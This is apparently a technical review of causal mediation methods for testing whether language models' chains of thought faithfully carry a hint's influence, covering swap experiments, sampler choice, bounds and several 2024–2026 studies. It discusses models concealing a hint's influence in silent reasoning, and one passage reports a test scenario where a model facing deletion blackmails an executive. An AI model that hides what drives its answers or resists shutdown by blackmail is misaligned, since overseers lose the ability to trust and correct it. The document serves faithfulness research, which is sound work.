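Recording the rest of the chain and adjusting for it does not solve the problem for natural effects. Finding θ(1,0) for the claim would require the rest of the chain to be in its hinted form where it influences the answer directly and, at the same time, in its unhinted form where it leads up to the claim. The two forms are related because many of the same factors shape the chain under both prompts, but no recorded run contains both forms. Intermediate confounders are common in human studies, and Liu, Williams and colleagues (2025) stress in *General targeted machine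 learning for modern causal mediation analysis* that such confounders violate the cross-world assumption whether or not anyone measures them.

The same difficulty arises when the mediator is a single step of the chain, because the hint may have altered earlier steps that affect both that step and the answer. A researcher who can run the model can still measure the step's effect on the answer by replacing the step and leaving everything else unchanged. But the researcher has to choose which version of the earlier steps to keep, and that choice determines which effect is measured.

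Outside researchers may also lack access to the raw chain of reasoning, because many frontier models of 2026, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, show users only a summary. The summary cannot influence the answer, so its true indirect effect is zero, but the mediation formula could still estimate a large one because the summary reflects the raw chain. If the raw chain contains a false sentence that carries the hint's influence, and the summary omits it, that influence will look like a direct effect. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model bypassed its reasoning. The company that runs the model can avoid both errors by using the raw chain.

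Agents are also influenced by the results of the tools they call, such as search engines. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the state from which an agent acts as its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to search for "Hohokam temple mounds", and the results shape both its later reasoning and its answer. If M includes only the model's own words, the search results are an intermediate confounder. The argument holds again if M also includes those results and everything else the model reads before answering. This is harder to arrange when the agent has changed a file or database that it consults later, because pasting text does not restore the earlier version. Shah used simulated tools with repeatable results and left tools with real side effects for later work.

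### Average effects and effects in one run

The four cells are averages over many draws. Someone reading one troubling chain may instead want to know whether the model would have answered Mississippian in that run without the professor's remark. Answering this requires changing the prompt while keeping the sampling noise the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes such counterfactuals from interventions, which allow new noise.

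The model's probabilities do not determine whether a run that answered B with the hint would still answer B without it. Suppose that removing the hint lowers the probability of B from 0.6 to 0.4. One sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks B if the number is below B's probability. With the same number, two-thirds of the runs that gave B with the hint would still give B without it. Another sampler picks B with the hint if the number is below 0.6, and without the hint if it is above 0.6, so none of those runs would still give B. Both samplers match the model's probabilities, and the hint's average effect is 0.2 with either one, but whether a claim about a single run is true nearly always depends on which sampler was used.

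Chatzi and colleagues therefore specify a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When they change the text, they reuse the same random numbers, which favours continuations that resemble the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that actually occurred. If such a method indicates that a run would have ended the same way without the hint, the choice of sampler is part of the reason.

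For the complete chain, the average effects do not depend on the choice of sampler, because any sampler with the right probabilities gives the same four cells. The choice matters when researchers try to attribute one run's outcome to one of its steps, as Shah does for agents that have made a harmful decision. Shah redraws a step and lets the agent continue with fresh noise. This also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect.

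Mahale shows how bad this can get in an artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The decisive step is a retrieval, whose value is set by a coin toss. The last step is a tool call, which copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. The other two steps are also coin tosses, but they affect nothing. In the run that Mahale analyses, the retrieval and the tool call both equal 1, so the outcome is 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome after redrawing each step.

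| Step | Fresh noise afterwards | Same noise afterwards | Later steps held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, the first inert step has the same effect as the decisive one. Redrawing the inert step also redraws the retrieval, so the outcome returns to its average of 0.5 in both cases. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more runs would not separate them. Reusing the original noise does separate them in this run. The decisive step's effect can then also be split into a direct part of −0.25, with the tool call held at its original value, and a mediated part of −0.25.

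Shared noise can also hide a step's effect. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. The outcome is then the average of a 1 and a 0, and changing the retrieval only swaps them. The decisive step's total effect is therefore exactly zero, although its direct effect still has a magnitude of 0.25. This means that a total effect of zero in one run does not show that a step did nothing. The exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and it disappeared at every other weighting Mahale tried. Partial cancellation could still make a step look less important than it is.

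Sharing noise between real texts is also difficult. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the random seed is not enough, because the original and altered inputs can have different numbers of tokens. Mahale compared ways of matching the noise when two token distributions differed by 18%, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. The best possible method picked the same token 82% of the time. Reusing one random number did so as little as 0.4% of the time in one test with a large vocabulary. These tests used artificial distributions, so only the 82% applies to any two distributions that differ by 18%.

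Another concern when holding later steps fixed is how often the system would have produced those steps by itself, which Mahale calls *pin plausibility*. In the artificial chain, the direct effect requires keeping the tool call at 1 after redrawing the retrieval. The system would produce that tool call 90% of the time if the retrieval stays at 1, but only 10% of the time if it changes to 0. Averaging the two cases gives 50% however faithfully the tool call copies the retrieval, so Mahale reports them separately. The second case matters more because the direct effect comes entirely from runs in which the retrieval changed. The same check applies to a chain pasted under another prompt, where it measures how likely the model would have been to write that chain there.

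### Effects that avoid cross-world claims

When M is not the complete chain, or when researchers have only recorded runs to work with, they can estimate a different effect or accept a range of values for the original one.

*Separable effects* are defined by splitting the treatment into two components, rather than by combining the treatment from one world with the mediator from another. Robins and colleagues develop the smoking example with nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Then smoking nicotine-free cigarettes has the same outcome as smoking with blood pressure held at the level it would have without smoking. This outcome can be observed in a single world, and a future trial of these cigarettes could prove the claim wrong. *Bounds for causal mediation effects*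 (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) describes the required trial, which has four arms: both components together, each one alone, and neither.

Swapping the complete chain is a trial of this kind. The prompt used while the model writes the chain can affect the answer only through the chain's text, and the prompt used while it answers comes too late to affect the chain. The four cells are the trial's four arms, so a researcher who can run the model does not need the cross-world assumption. This approach is hard to extend to a coded claim, because one part of the hint would have to change only the claim and another part would have to change everything else.

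*Randomised interventional effects*, which use random draws of the mediator, remain identified even when there is an intermediate confounder, if researchers have measured it and there is no other confounding. But Miles shows that the indirect effect defined this way can be nonzero when no individual has a mediated effect.

In a simplified version of this problem, the hint adds the temple-mound claim to the chain in half the runs, but the model would answer Mississippian with or without it. In the other half, the hint never adds the claim, but the model would answer Hohokam if the claim appeared. The hint therefore never changes an answer by adding the claim. Now suppose the claim's presence or absence in each run is set to match a randomly drawn hinted chain. The claim then appears in half the runs, and the model answers Hohokam in half of those, so the probability of Hohokam is 0.25. If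 the draws come from unhinted chains, which never contain the claim, the probability is zero, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

If a variable that the hint does not affect distinguished the two kinds of run, drawing claims separately within each kind would correctly give an effect of zero. In Miles's counterexample, the treatment affects the distinguishing variable, and drawing within its levels does not correct the effect. Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that such cases would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", since the people whose mediator changes must be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that excluding these cases is an additional assumption. Even under that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. It still describes what would happen if someone changed the distribution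 of the mediator, which may be all that a policy-maker needs, but it is weaker evidence about how a model reached its answers.

Miles's objection does not affect the complete chain. The cross-world assumption holds for the complete chain, so the interventional and natural effects are equal as long as the researcher draws each replacement chain from the same question.

Liu and colleagues discuss a newer alternative, *recanting twins*, which uses random copies of the intermediate confounder to divide the total effect among separate paths. For a single reasoning step, these paths would include one through the earlier steps alone and one through the earlier steps and then the step itself. The effect assigned to a path is zero whenever no individual has an effect along that path, so this approach avoids Miles's problem.

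Researchers can also drop the cross-world assumption and calculate *bounds*, the range of effects that the data allow. In the two-chain example, the outcome is now whether the model answers Hohokam. Without the hint, 90% of cases have the Mississippian chain. With the hint and that chain, the model answers Hohokam in 20% of cases. These two groups must share at least 10% of all cases and can share at most 20%. For the Hohokam chain, the groups are 10% and 95%, which share between 5% and 10%. So θ(1,0) lies between 0.15 and 0.30, compared with 0.275 from the mediation formula. If θ(0,0) is 0.105, the natural direct effect lies between 0.045 and 0.195.

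These bounds exclude zero, so the hint must have some direct effect, however the two worlds are related. Bounds are often less informative than this, and in one simulation by Andrews and Didelez they ran from −0.424 to 0.566. The calculation also assumes no ordinary confounding between the mediator and the answer, and that assumption is doubtful when the mediator is a claim coded from a longer chain. Other bounds require only random assignment of the treatment, but Breum and colleagues prove that, with a single mediator and no intermediate confounder, they are never narrower than the bounds used here.

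## Measuring the effects by swapping reasoning between prompts

A researcher who can run the model can fill all four cells with the following procedure.

1. Fix a pair of prompts for each question that differ only in the hint. Choose the hinted option now and use it in all four cells.
2. Sample several chains under each version, for example five.
3. Cut each chain before it states its final answer.
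4. Place each chain after each prompt, followed by the same short cue, such as "The answer is (".
5. Read the probability of each option as the next token.
6. Average over the chains within each question, which gives four numbers per question, then average over questions.
7. Bootstrap over questions. Draw a new set of questions of the same size, at random and with replacement, and recompute every effect. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

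With five chains per version, each question needs ten chains and twenty readings. The readings take little compute because each is a single pass over text that already exists. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiments took a few minutes each, while sampling 128 chains per question for a different test took several hours to several days.

### Sampling, reading and cutting

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives one chain per prompt and removes sampling noise. But θ(a,b) is an average over the chains the model would write, and the greedy chain may not be typical. Suppose the professor's remark leads the model to argue for Hohokam in 40% of its chains, and the greedy chain is one of the other 60%. A greedy test would then find no indirect effect on that question. Lowering the temperature makes the sampler favour probable tokens more strongly, and *Adding Error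 Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against doing this just to reduce noise. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, so it scores 2/3 on average. Under greedy decoding it answers correctly whenever that chance exceeds 1/2, and its score rises to 3/4. Greedy decoding makes sense when the system under study also runs that way.

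The final answer doesn't need to be sampled. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities for tests in which the model answers immediately, because they remove the noise of sampling an answer. The same advice applies here, because the answer is a single token once the chain is fixed. Sampling the chain still adds noise, which is why several are sampled.

After an unfamiliar chain, the model might put more probability on "Wait" or a formatting mark than on any answer option, which would lower the hinted answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the argument. Researchers should therefore report the total probability on the listed options in each cell, and check whether the effects change when they rescale the options' probabilities to sum to 1.

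Where the chain of reasoning is cut matters more than any of this. Zaman and Srivastava give two chains for a question about what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". When metadata in the prompt points to "open", it writes that the path must be unobstructed and concludes that it must be open. If that conclusion stays in the chain, a model can copy it with or without the metadata. The indirect effect will then be large even if the earlier steps contributed little, and the metadata may have produced the concluding sentence directly. If the chain stops at "unobstructed", the indirect effect measures how far the argument itself pushes the model towards "open". The rule for cutting has to search for both option letters and answer words, because this conclusion contains only the word.

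Cutting also changes the mediator, so any influence the hint has through the concluding sentence now counts as direct. The test is worth running both with and without the cut, because the difference between the two results is the part of the indirect effect that depends on the stated conclusion. When a chain contains an early answer followed by checking, a cut at the first statement of the answer removes most of the text, so a researcher can report the effect at several cut points.

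### How many questions the test needs

Each question gives one difference for each effect. For the natural direct effect, it is the question's value for θ(1,0) minus its value for θ(0,0). If dᵢ is the difference for question i, d̄ is the average and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / √n.

The numerator is the standard deviation of the differences, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of d̄. If the standard deviation is 0.4, estimating an effect to within ±0.03 requires n = (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.03)², or about 680 questions. Detecting a true effect of 0.03 with 80% probability requires about 1,400 questions, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

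Taking differences within a question greatly reduces the number of questions needed. The hinted answer is plausible in every cell for some questions and in none for others, and subtraction removes this shared variation. Suppose each cell has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions and the correlation between two cells is 0.5. Their difference then also has a standard deviation of 0.4. An analyst who treated the two cells as separate samples would use 0.57 and conclude that the test needed about 1,370 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally because it improves precision without requiring more data.

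Sampling more chains per question also reduces the number of questions needed, but only up to a point. Suppose the true effect varies between questions with a variance of 0.09, and using one chain per version adds another 0.07, for a total of 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4). Five chains per version reduce the second variance to 0.014, and about 440 questions are then enough for ±0.03. Even with unlimited chains, about 380 would be needed. The direct effect usually gains less from extra chains than the indirect effect does, because both of its readings use the same unhinted chain, so much of the variation from that chain cancels.

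The ten chains for each of the 680 questions are not independent observations, so the bootstrap has to draw whole questions, keeping each question's four cells together. If several questions share a passage, it has to draw whole passages. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test whose questions share passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the standard-error formula works well. It is more useful for ratios such as the mediated share.

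### An earlier test that changed the question

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, described their study as the first to use causal mediation analysis to test whether models reason faithfully over their chains of thought. They tested twelve models on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a set of questions about causes. They changed the question rather than adding a hint. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and each version had its own chain of thought. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, and the researchers removed the poor ones by hand.

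The indirect effect was the fall in accuracy when the model kept the original question but received the reasoning chain for the altered one. The direct effect was the fall when the model kept the original chain but received the altered question. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40 percentage points and a direct effect of 22. On GSM8K, its indirect effect was 21 and its direct effect 30, because it often identified the swapped-in steps as wrong and solved the problem again. ChatGPT's indirect effect on GSM8K was 56 and its direct effect was 1.

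A small indirect effect in this design may not be a fault, because a model given a question about Vulcan and a reasoning chain about Neptune can answer well by ignoring the chain. When the prompts differ only by a hint, the question stays the same, so a chain from either prompt is at least on topic for the other.

Paul and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 wrote all the chains, and called the results "controlled" effects. That term usually refers to fixing the mediator at one value for everyone, but here each question still had its own chain. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 15.3 points in the natural version to 2.6 with GPT-4's chains, while its direct effect rose from 9.1 to 13.6. A test of whether a model's own reasoning mediates its answers should therefore use chains that the model wrote.

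### Hints that the chain does not mention

In a study that appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava kept the question fixed and changed the hint. They tested three small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it, on 2,376 questions from ARC-Easy, 500 from OpenbookQA and 229 from StrategyQA. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, answered only the OpenbookQA and StrategyQA questions. Each model received the professor's opinion, the metadata and the black squares as hints.

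They wrote x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, c and c_h for the chains that these produced, and p_h for the probability of the hinted answer. Their two effects are

NDE = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)].

The first formula is θ(1,0) − θ(0,0), the natural direct effect. The second is θ(0,1) − θ(0,0), the pure indirect effect. Neither uses θ(1,1), so their sum leaves out any interaction and may not equal the total effect. In the earlier worked example, they would add up to 0.50, while the total effect is 0.75.

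This affects how the two paths compare. In that example, the pure indirect effect exceeds the direct effect by 0.10, but the natural indirect effect exceeds it by 0.35. A negative interaction could reverse which path has the larger effect. Adding the fourth cell would have taken little extra work, since the researchers already had a hinted chain for every question and needed only to read the answer's probability after it.

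*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the direct and mediated effects always sum to the total. Mahale removed an earlier check that this sum was correct to within 10⁻¹⁶ because it tested only the computer's arithmetic. The useful check compared each effect with a value worked out by hand for an artificial system. Likewise, if the two effects in a swap experiment have the right sum, that is no evidence that either is correct.

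The professor's hint had a positive pure indirect effect on the hinted answer through chains that did not mention the professor, for all three small models on all three datasets. Every 95% interval, computed from 10,000 bootstrap samples with a correction for bias and skew, excluded zero. Zaman and Srivastava concluded that a chain can carry part of a hint's influence without disclosing it, and so is not purely an after-the-fact explanation. Among the larger models, the effect was clearly different from zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on both datasets and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA.

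One of their printed examples shows how this might happen. The question is whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. The unhinted chain first describes mercury's viscosity as very low, then contradicts this by attributing the coin's lack of movement to high viscosity, and the answer is no. In the hinted chain, the viscosity stays low, the flowing mercury pulls the coin along, and the answer is yes. That argument could persuade someone who had never seen the professor's remark, and it could have the same effect on a model.

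But the printed chains also include their conclusions, such as "So, the answer is: A) Yes." If the mediation analysis used the chains in that form, the model could produce an indirect effect above zero just by copying the stated answer. That effect would still be evidence that the model uses its chain. It would not show that the sentences about viscosity affected the answer, because the hint could have determined the conclusion regardless of the argument.

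### How the balance changed with the hint

Neither effect was consistently larger under the professor's hint. For gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was significantly larger on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The other hints gave clearer patterns, with the direct effect generally larger under the metadata hint and the indirect effect generally larger under the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata openly reveals the answer, so the model can take it from the prompt and rationalise it afterwards, while the black squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning. This is plausible, but the two hints differ in other ways, including the worked examples that come with the squares. Varying how openly a single kind of hint reveals the answer would test the explanation.

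They also measured the effects on the combined probability of the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often on this measure than on the probability of the hinted answer, and they inferred that silent chains work partly by suppressing the alternatives. But if the options' probabilities summed to 1, any rise in the hinted answer would exactly match the fall in the others, and the two measures would agree. They used probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary, so a disagreement means that probability moved to or from tokens that are not options. Part of the apparent suppression may therefore be a change in how likely the model is to name any option at that point, which could be settled by rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1.

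Qwen-3-32B behaved differently from the other models. Under the metadata hint, its pure indirect effect was negative on both datasets. The chain it wrote with the metadata in view made the hinted answer less likely in a prompt without the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the chains of reasoning models may play a suppressive role. This could happen if the model argues for its original answer in the chain and then gives the metadata's answer anyway. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the chain with three dots and left the metadata in the prompt. On StrategyQA, the model's answer did not change in any of 160 cases, which fits that account. On OpenbookQA, it changed in 36 of 146, so there the chain helped maintain the hinted answer.

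The negative effect also cannot be larger in size than θ(0,0), because a probability cannot fall below zero. The hinted option was always one the model had rejected, and θ(0,0) is usually small for such options. A negative sign here is compatible with a chain that has very little influence on the answer.

### Which chains entered the analysis

The mediation results apply only to chains that do not mention the hint, so they depend on how the researchers identified those chains. For the hint-mention test, they used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as a judge. For the mediation analysis, the appendix suggests that they used a stricter filter based on words. This would explain why they dropped Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA, even though the judge had found chains there that did not mention the hint.

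That makes the judge's mistakes less damaging to the mediation results than to the rest of the study. On 100 chains labelled by people, the judge had 80% accuracy, 36% precision and 31% recall. Those rates imply that it flagged 14 chains as acknowledging the hint, 5 of them correctly, and missed 11 of the 16 that did acknowledge it. Labelling every chain silent would have been 84% accurate. The two kinds of error almost cancelled, so the judge counted 86 silent chains when there were 84. It can therefore give a fair estimate of how often chains are silent, but it is a poor guide to which ones are. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried on the same sample, reached 87% accuracy and 80% precision but missed 12 of the 16.

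The analysis also seems to have kept only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often wrote nothing usable under the black squares. Among its switched answers, 8 silent chains on ARC-Easy, 5 on StrategyQA and 3 on OpenbookQA contained any reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava kept ARC-Easy but left out StrategyQA and OpenbookQA for lack of data, as one would expect if the mediation analysis used the same chains. In that case, the ARC-Easy estimate for this model rests on about eight chains, which would give an interval of roughly ±0.28 if the standard deviation were 0.4.

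Selecting switched answers also favours chains that argue for the hinted option. This selection and the conclusions left in the text would together make a positive indirect effect likely from the start. Swapping chains across all the questions, with each chain cut before its conclusion, would test the same claim more strictly.

### How mediation compares with the other measures

Zaman and Srivastava applied three other measures to the same models. The *hint-mention* test covers only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, and a chain counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. The *filler-token* test replaces the whole chain with three dots and leaves the hint in the prompt. The chain counts as faithful if the answer changes. The *unlearning* test trains the model to be less likely to write one reasoning step, then asks the question again without any chain. The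 chain counts as faithful if unlearning any of its steps changes that answer. The researchers ran the filler-token and unlearning tests only on chains that had failed the hint-mention test. The table gives some of their results for the professor's hint.

| Model and dataset | Silent chains among switched answers | Answer changed with filler | Answer changed by unlearning a step |
|---|---|---|---|
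| gemma-3-4b-it, ARC-Easy | 1,181 of 1,427 (83%) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| gemma-3-4b-it, StrategyQA | 83 of 102 (81%) | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Easy | 158 of 161 (98%) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, OpenbookQA | 54 of 54 (100%) | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | 110 of 143 (77%) | 13 of 110 (12%) | not run |

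For gemma-3-4b-it on StrategyQA, removing the chain never changed the answer, yet the pure indirect effect was above zero. The model gives the hinted answer with or without its reasoning when the professor's remark is in the prompt, but the chain can still push it towards that answer when the remark is gone. Either one may be enough, so removing only one has no visible effect. Part of the gap could also come from how the outcome is measured, since the filler-token test records only changed answers and the mediation analysis records any change in probability.

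The filler-token test also differs from the indirect effect because it compares the hinted chain with no reasoning, rather than with the chain the model would have written without the hint. A chain could be essential for working out an answer and still carry none of the hint's influence.

Unlearning differs even more, because it changes the model's parameters and measures the answer without a chain. A positive result suggests that the model uses the knowledge a step expresses, but the step's text may still have no effect on the answer. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. In trials with gemma-3-4b-it on ARC-Easy, the share of chains that counted as faithful rose from 3% at the lowest rate to 100% at the highest, while the share of unrelated answers that were preserved fell from 100% to 31%. The researchers aimed for a rate that preserved at least 95% of unrelated answers.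 Even then, a chain with many steps has many chances to count as faithful by accident.

Whether a chain mentions the hint is a measure of disclosure. To support their view that many chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated how often at least one of k chains that led to the hinted answer would mention it. For gemma-3-4b-it with the professor's hint, the figure was close to 90% at k = 16. It stayed below 50% for the other small models and hardly rose at all with the metadata or black-squares hints. Even the 90% figure is compatible with infrequent disclosure. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, sixteen chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a user who read a single chain would usually not see the hint mentioned.

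In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint-mention tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness "remains a dangerous risk". Their reply concerns disclosure and does not refute the mediation result.

### Where in the chain the effect builds up

Swapping a whole chain of thought gives one number for the entire chain. *Thought Branches* measures how the effect changes as more of the chain is included. The study gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the professor's hint on MMLU questions and kept 40 on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, it selected one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It placed the chain's first sentence under the unhinted prompt and had the model complete the response 100 times,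 then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the chain.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The authors call this "nudged reasoning", a series of small choices, each biased by the hint, about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Because the model keeps reasoning after the cut, it can still correct itself, so a bias that persists is more convincing than one that appears only when the researcher forces an immediate answer.

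Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, applied the procedure to 40 silent chains in which the same model had reached the wrong answer. Half came from prompts with a fabricated clinical claim and half from prompts that only asserted a wrong answer. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one-half about 35% of the way through the chain with the fabricated claim, compared with 72% with the bare assertion. In silent chains that resisted the wrong answer, its probability also fell earlier with the fabricated claim. The fabricated claim may act earlier because it changes the premises, while an assertion may have little effect on the reasoning until the model has to choose an answer.

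Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matched set of chains written without a cue, which limits what can be concluded from the rising curves in both studies. The curves come from chains that ended in the wrong answer, and pasting in more of such a chain will tend to produce that answer whatever led the model to write it. A suitable control would be a chain that reached the same wrong answer with no hint in the prompt. If its curve rose at the same point, the timing would reflect when the answer becomes fixed in chains of that kind and would not be evidence about the hint in particular.

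## How editing or swapping the reasoning can change what is measured

A swap experiment gives the model a chain that it did not write in response to the current prompt. If the model would almost never have written that chain under this prompt, its response may be a poor guide to ordinary runs. Suppose the hinted chain for the temple-mound question openly defers to the professor. The prompt without the hint doesn't mention a professor, so the model may give the whole chain less weight. θ(0,1) would then be lower than it would be for a chain that made the same case without mentioning anyone.

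The opposite swap, which puts a chain written without the hint into a prompt that includes it, is usually less strange. Such a chain doesn't mention the professor and supports the model's own answer. Models often write chains like this even when they see the hint, since hints usually change only a minority of answers. So θ(1,0), the cell used for the natural direct and indirect effects, tends to be safer than θ(0,1), which is used for the pure indirect effect.

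### What a swap and a hand edit estimate

A model's probabilities depend only on the text, so pasting in a chain does not in itself distort the measurement. A natural chain sampled under one prompt and pasted whole under the other gives a valid measurement of θ(1,0) or θ(0,1) as defined, even if the chain is unlikely under the second prompt. If the model discounts an unlikely chain, that is part of the effect. The result is hard to interpret, however, because researchers usually want to know how much the model relies on its chain in ordinary runs, when the chain fits the prompt.

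If the model gives less weight to an unhinted chain pasted under the hinted prompt, θ(1,0) rises. This moves part of the natural indirect effect into the direct effect, which will usually make the chain look less important than it is.

Editing the reasoning by hand, such as by changing a number or inserting a false sentence, creates a text m* that may be unlikely under both prompts. Comparing the answers before and after gives Y(a,m*) − Y(a,m), the effect of that particular edit. This shows whether the answer is sensitive to the reasoning, but it is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of the hint. If the answer changes little, that is poor evidence that the reasoning carries little of the hint's influence, because the hint might have changed the reasoning in a more coherent way.

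*Thought Branches* calls inserted text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* if not. In the study's scenario, a model reads company emails, learns that it faces deletion that day, finds out about an executive's affair, and sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into the model's reasoning. Off-policy sentences, which they wrote by hand or took from another model or another run, mostly had effects close to zero. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue repeatedly from the same point and kept the continuations that expressed the desired idea. Some of these insertions eliminated the blackmail entirely.

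The two kinds of insertion also differed in content. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which responded to a particular idea in the preceding sentence. That relevance may explain part of the resampled insertions' advantage. Insertions chosen with the help of the model's token probabilities were also less effective than resampled ones, so a sentence's being probable is not enough to match resampling. Off-policy edits are not always weak, though. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences failed to affect the next few words only 9% of the time, compared with 32% for resampled ones.

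### How models respond to altered text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish altered text from their own. They used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, that a model stated consistently across seven rewordings of the question. They then supplied the start of reasoning that favoured the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. When they asked it afterwards whether someone else had inserted any of its text, it identified about 35% of the altered reasoning and never flagged unaltered reasoning. With the strongest prompting they tried, it identified 95%.

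Models almost never mentioned the alteration when asked only to continue an altered conversation. In a quarter of the altered-reasoning cases, Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual choice but still attributed the reasoning to itself. A model's failure to mention a change is therefore weak evidence that it read the pasted reasoning normally.

When another model reworded the reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on content, with odds 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. This is fairly reassuring for swaps between a model's own chains, which keep its style. But a model that returns to its usual choice may be reacting to the text as foreign, or it may prefer indie games so strongly that a few sentences of argument make no difference, which would be an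 ordinary case of a weak chain.

Formatting can also reveal an alteration. In one set of replayed conversations, the software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags when judging whether the text was its own, and removing them changed its judgments.

### Changing one number in a sum

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that a test can disturb what it measures. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in small steps. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. It states the total twice more before giving it to the user. Because the model's wording varied between runs, the researchers used one template to generate 256 chains that differed only in their numbers.

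In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the chain and recorded the next number the model wrote. If the second sum begins with 611 instead of 511, a model that relies on that number should write 641. Across five kinds of step, the model gave the number implied by the edit an average of 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total it had just stated, it copied the altered total only about half the time. Kang and colleagues inferred that in the other half it had determined the answer independently of the chain.

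They then let the model continue after edits at 12 positions in each chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them.

| Continuation | What the model wrote | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | It acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | It carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
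| Recovery | It added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | It reasoned with the error, then stated the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, an edit introduced 500 into the sum 252 + 175, and the model subtracted 325 to get back to 427. Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as the model justifying an answer it already had, and correction and follow-through as signs of real reasoning. They acknowledge that correction is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the arithmetic, or the error may have clashed with a total it had already computed. The human sample covers only five sums, so Claude's percentages are probably the better guide to how common each type is.

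Kang and colleagues ran two further experiments on the model's internals at the second sum, where editing the text had worked 21.1% of the time. In the first, they replaced the number's activation with one from a run on a different sum, one layer at a time. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later ones mostly left the original. The researchers suggest that the early layers check a number against the rest of the chain, and that a replacement made after this check does not go through it.

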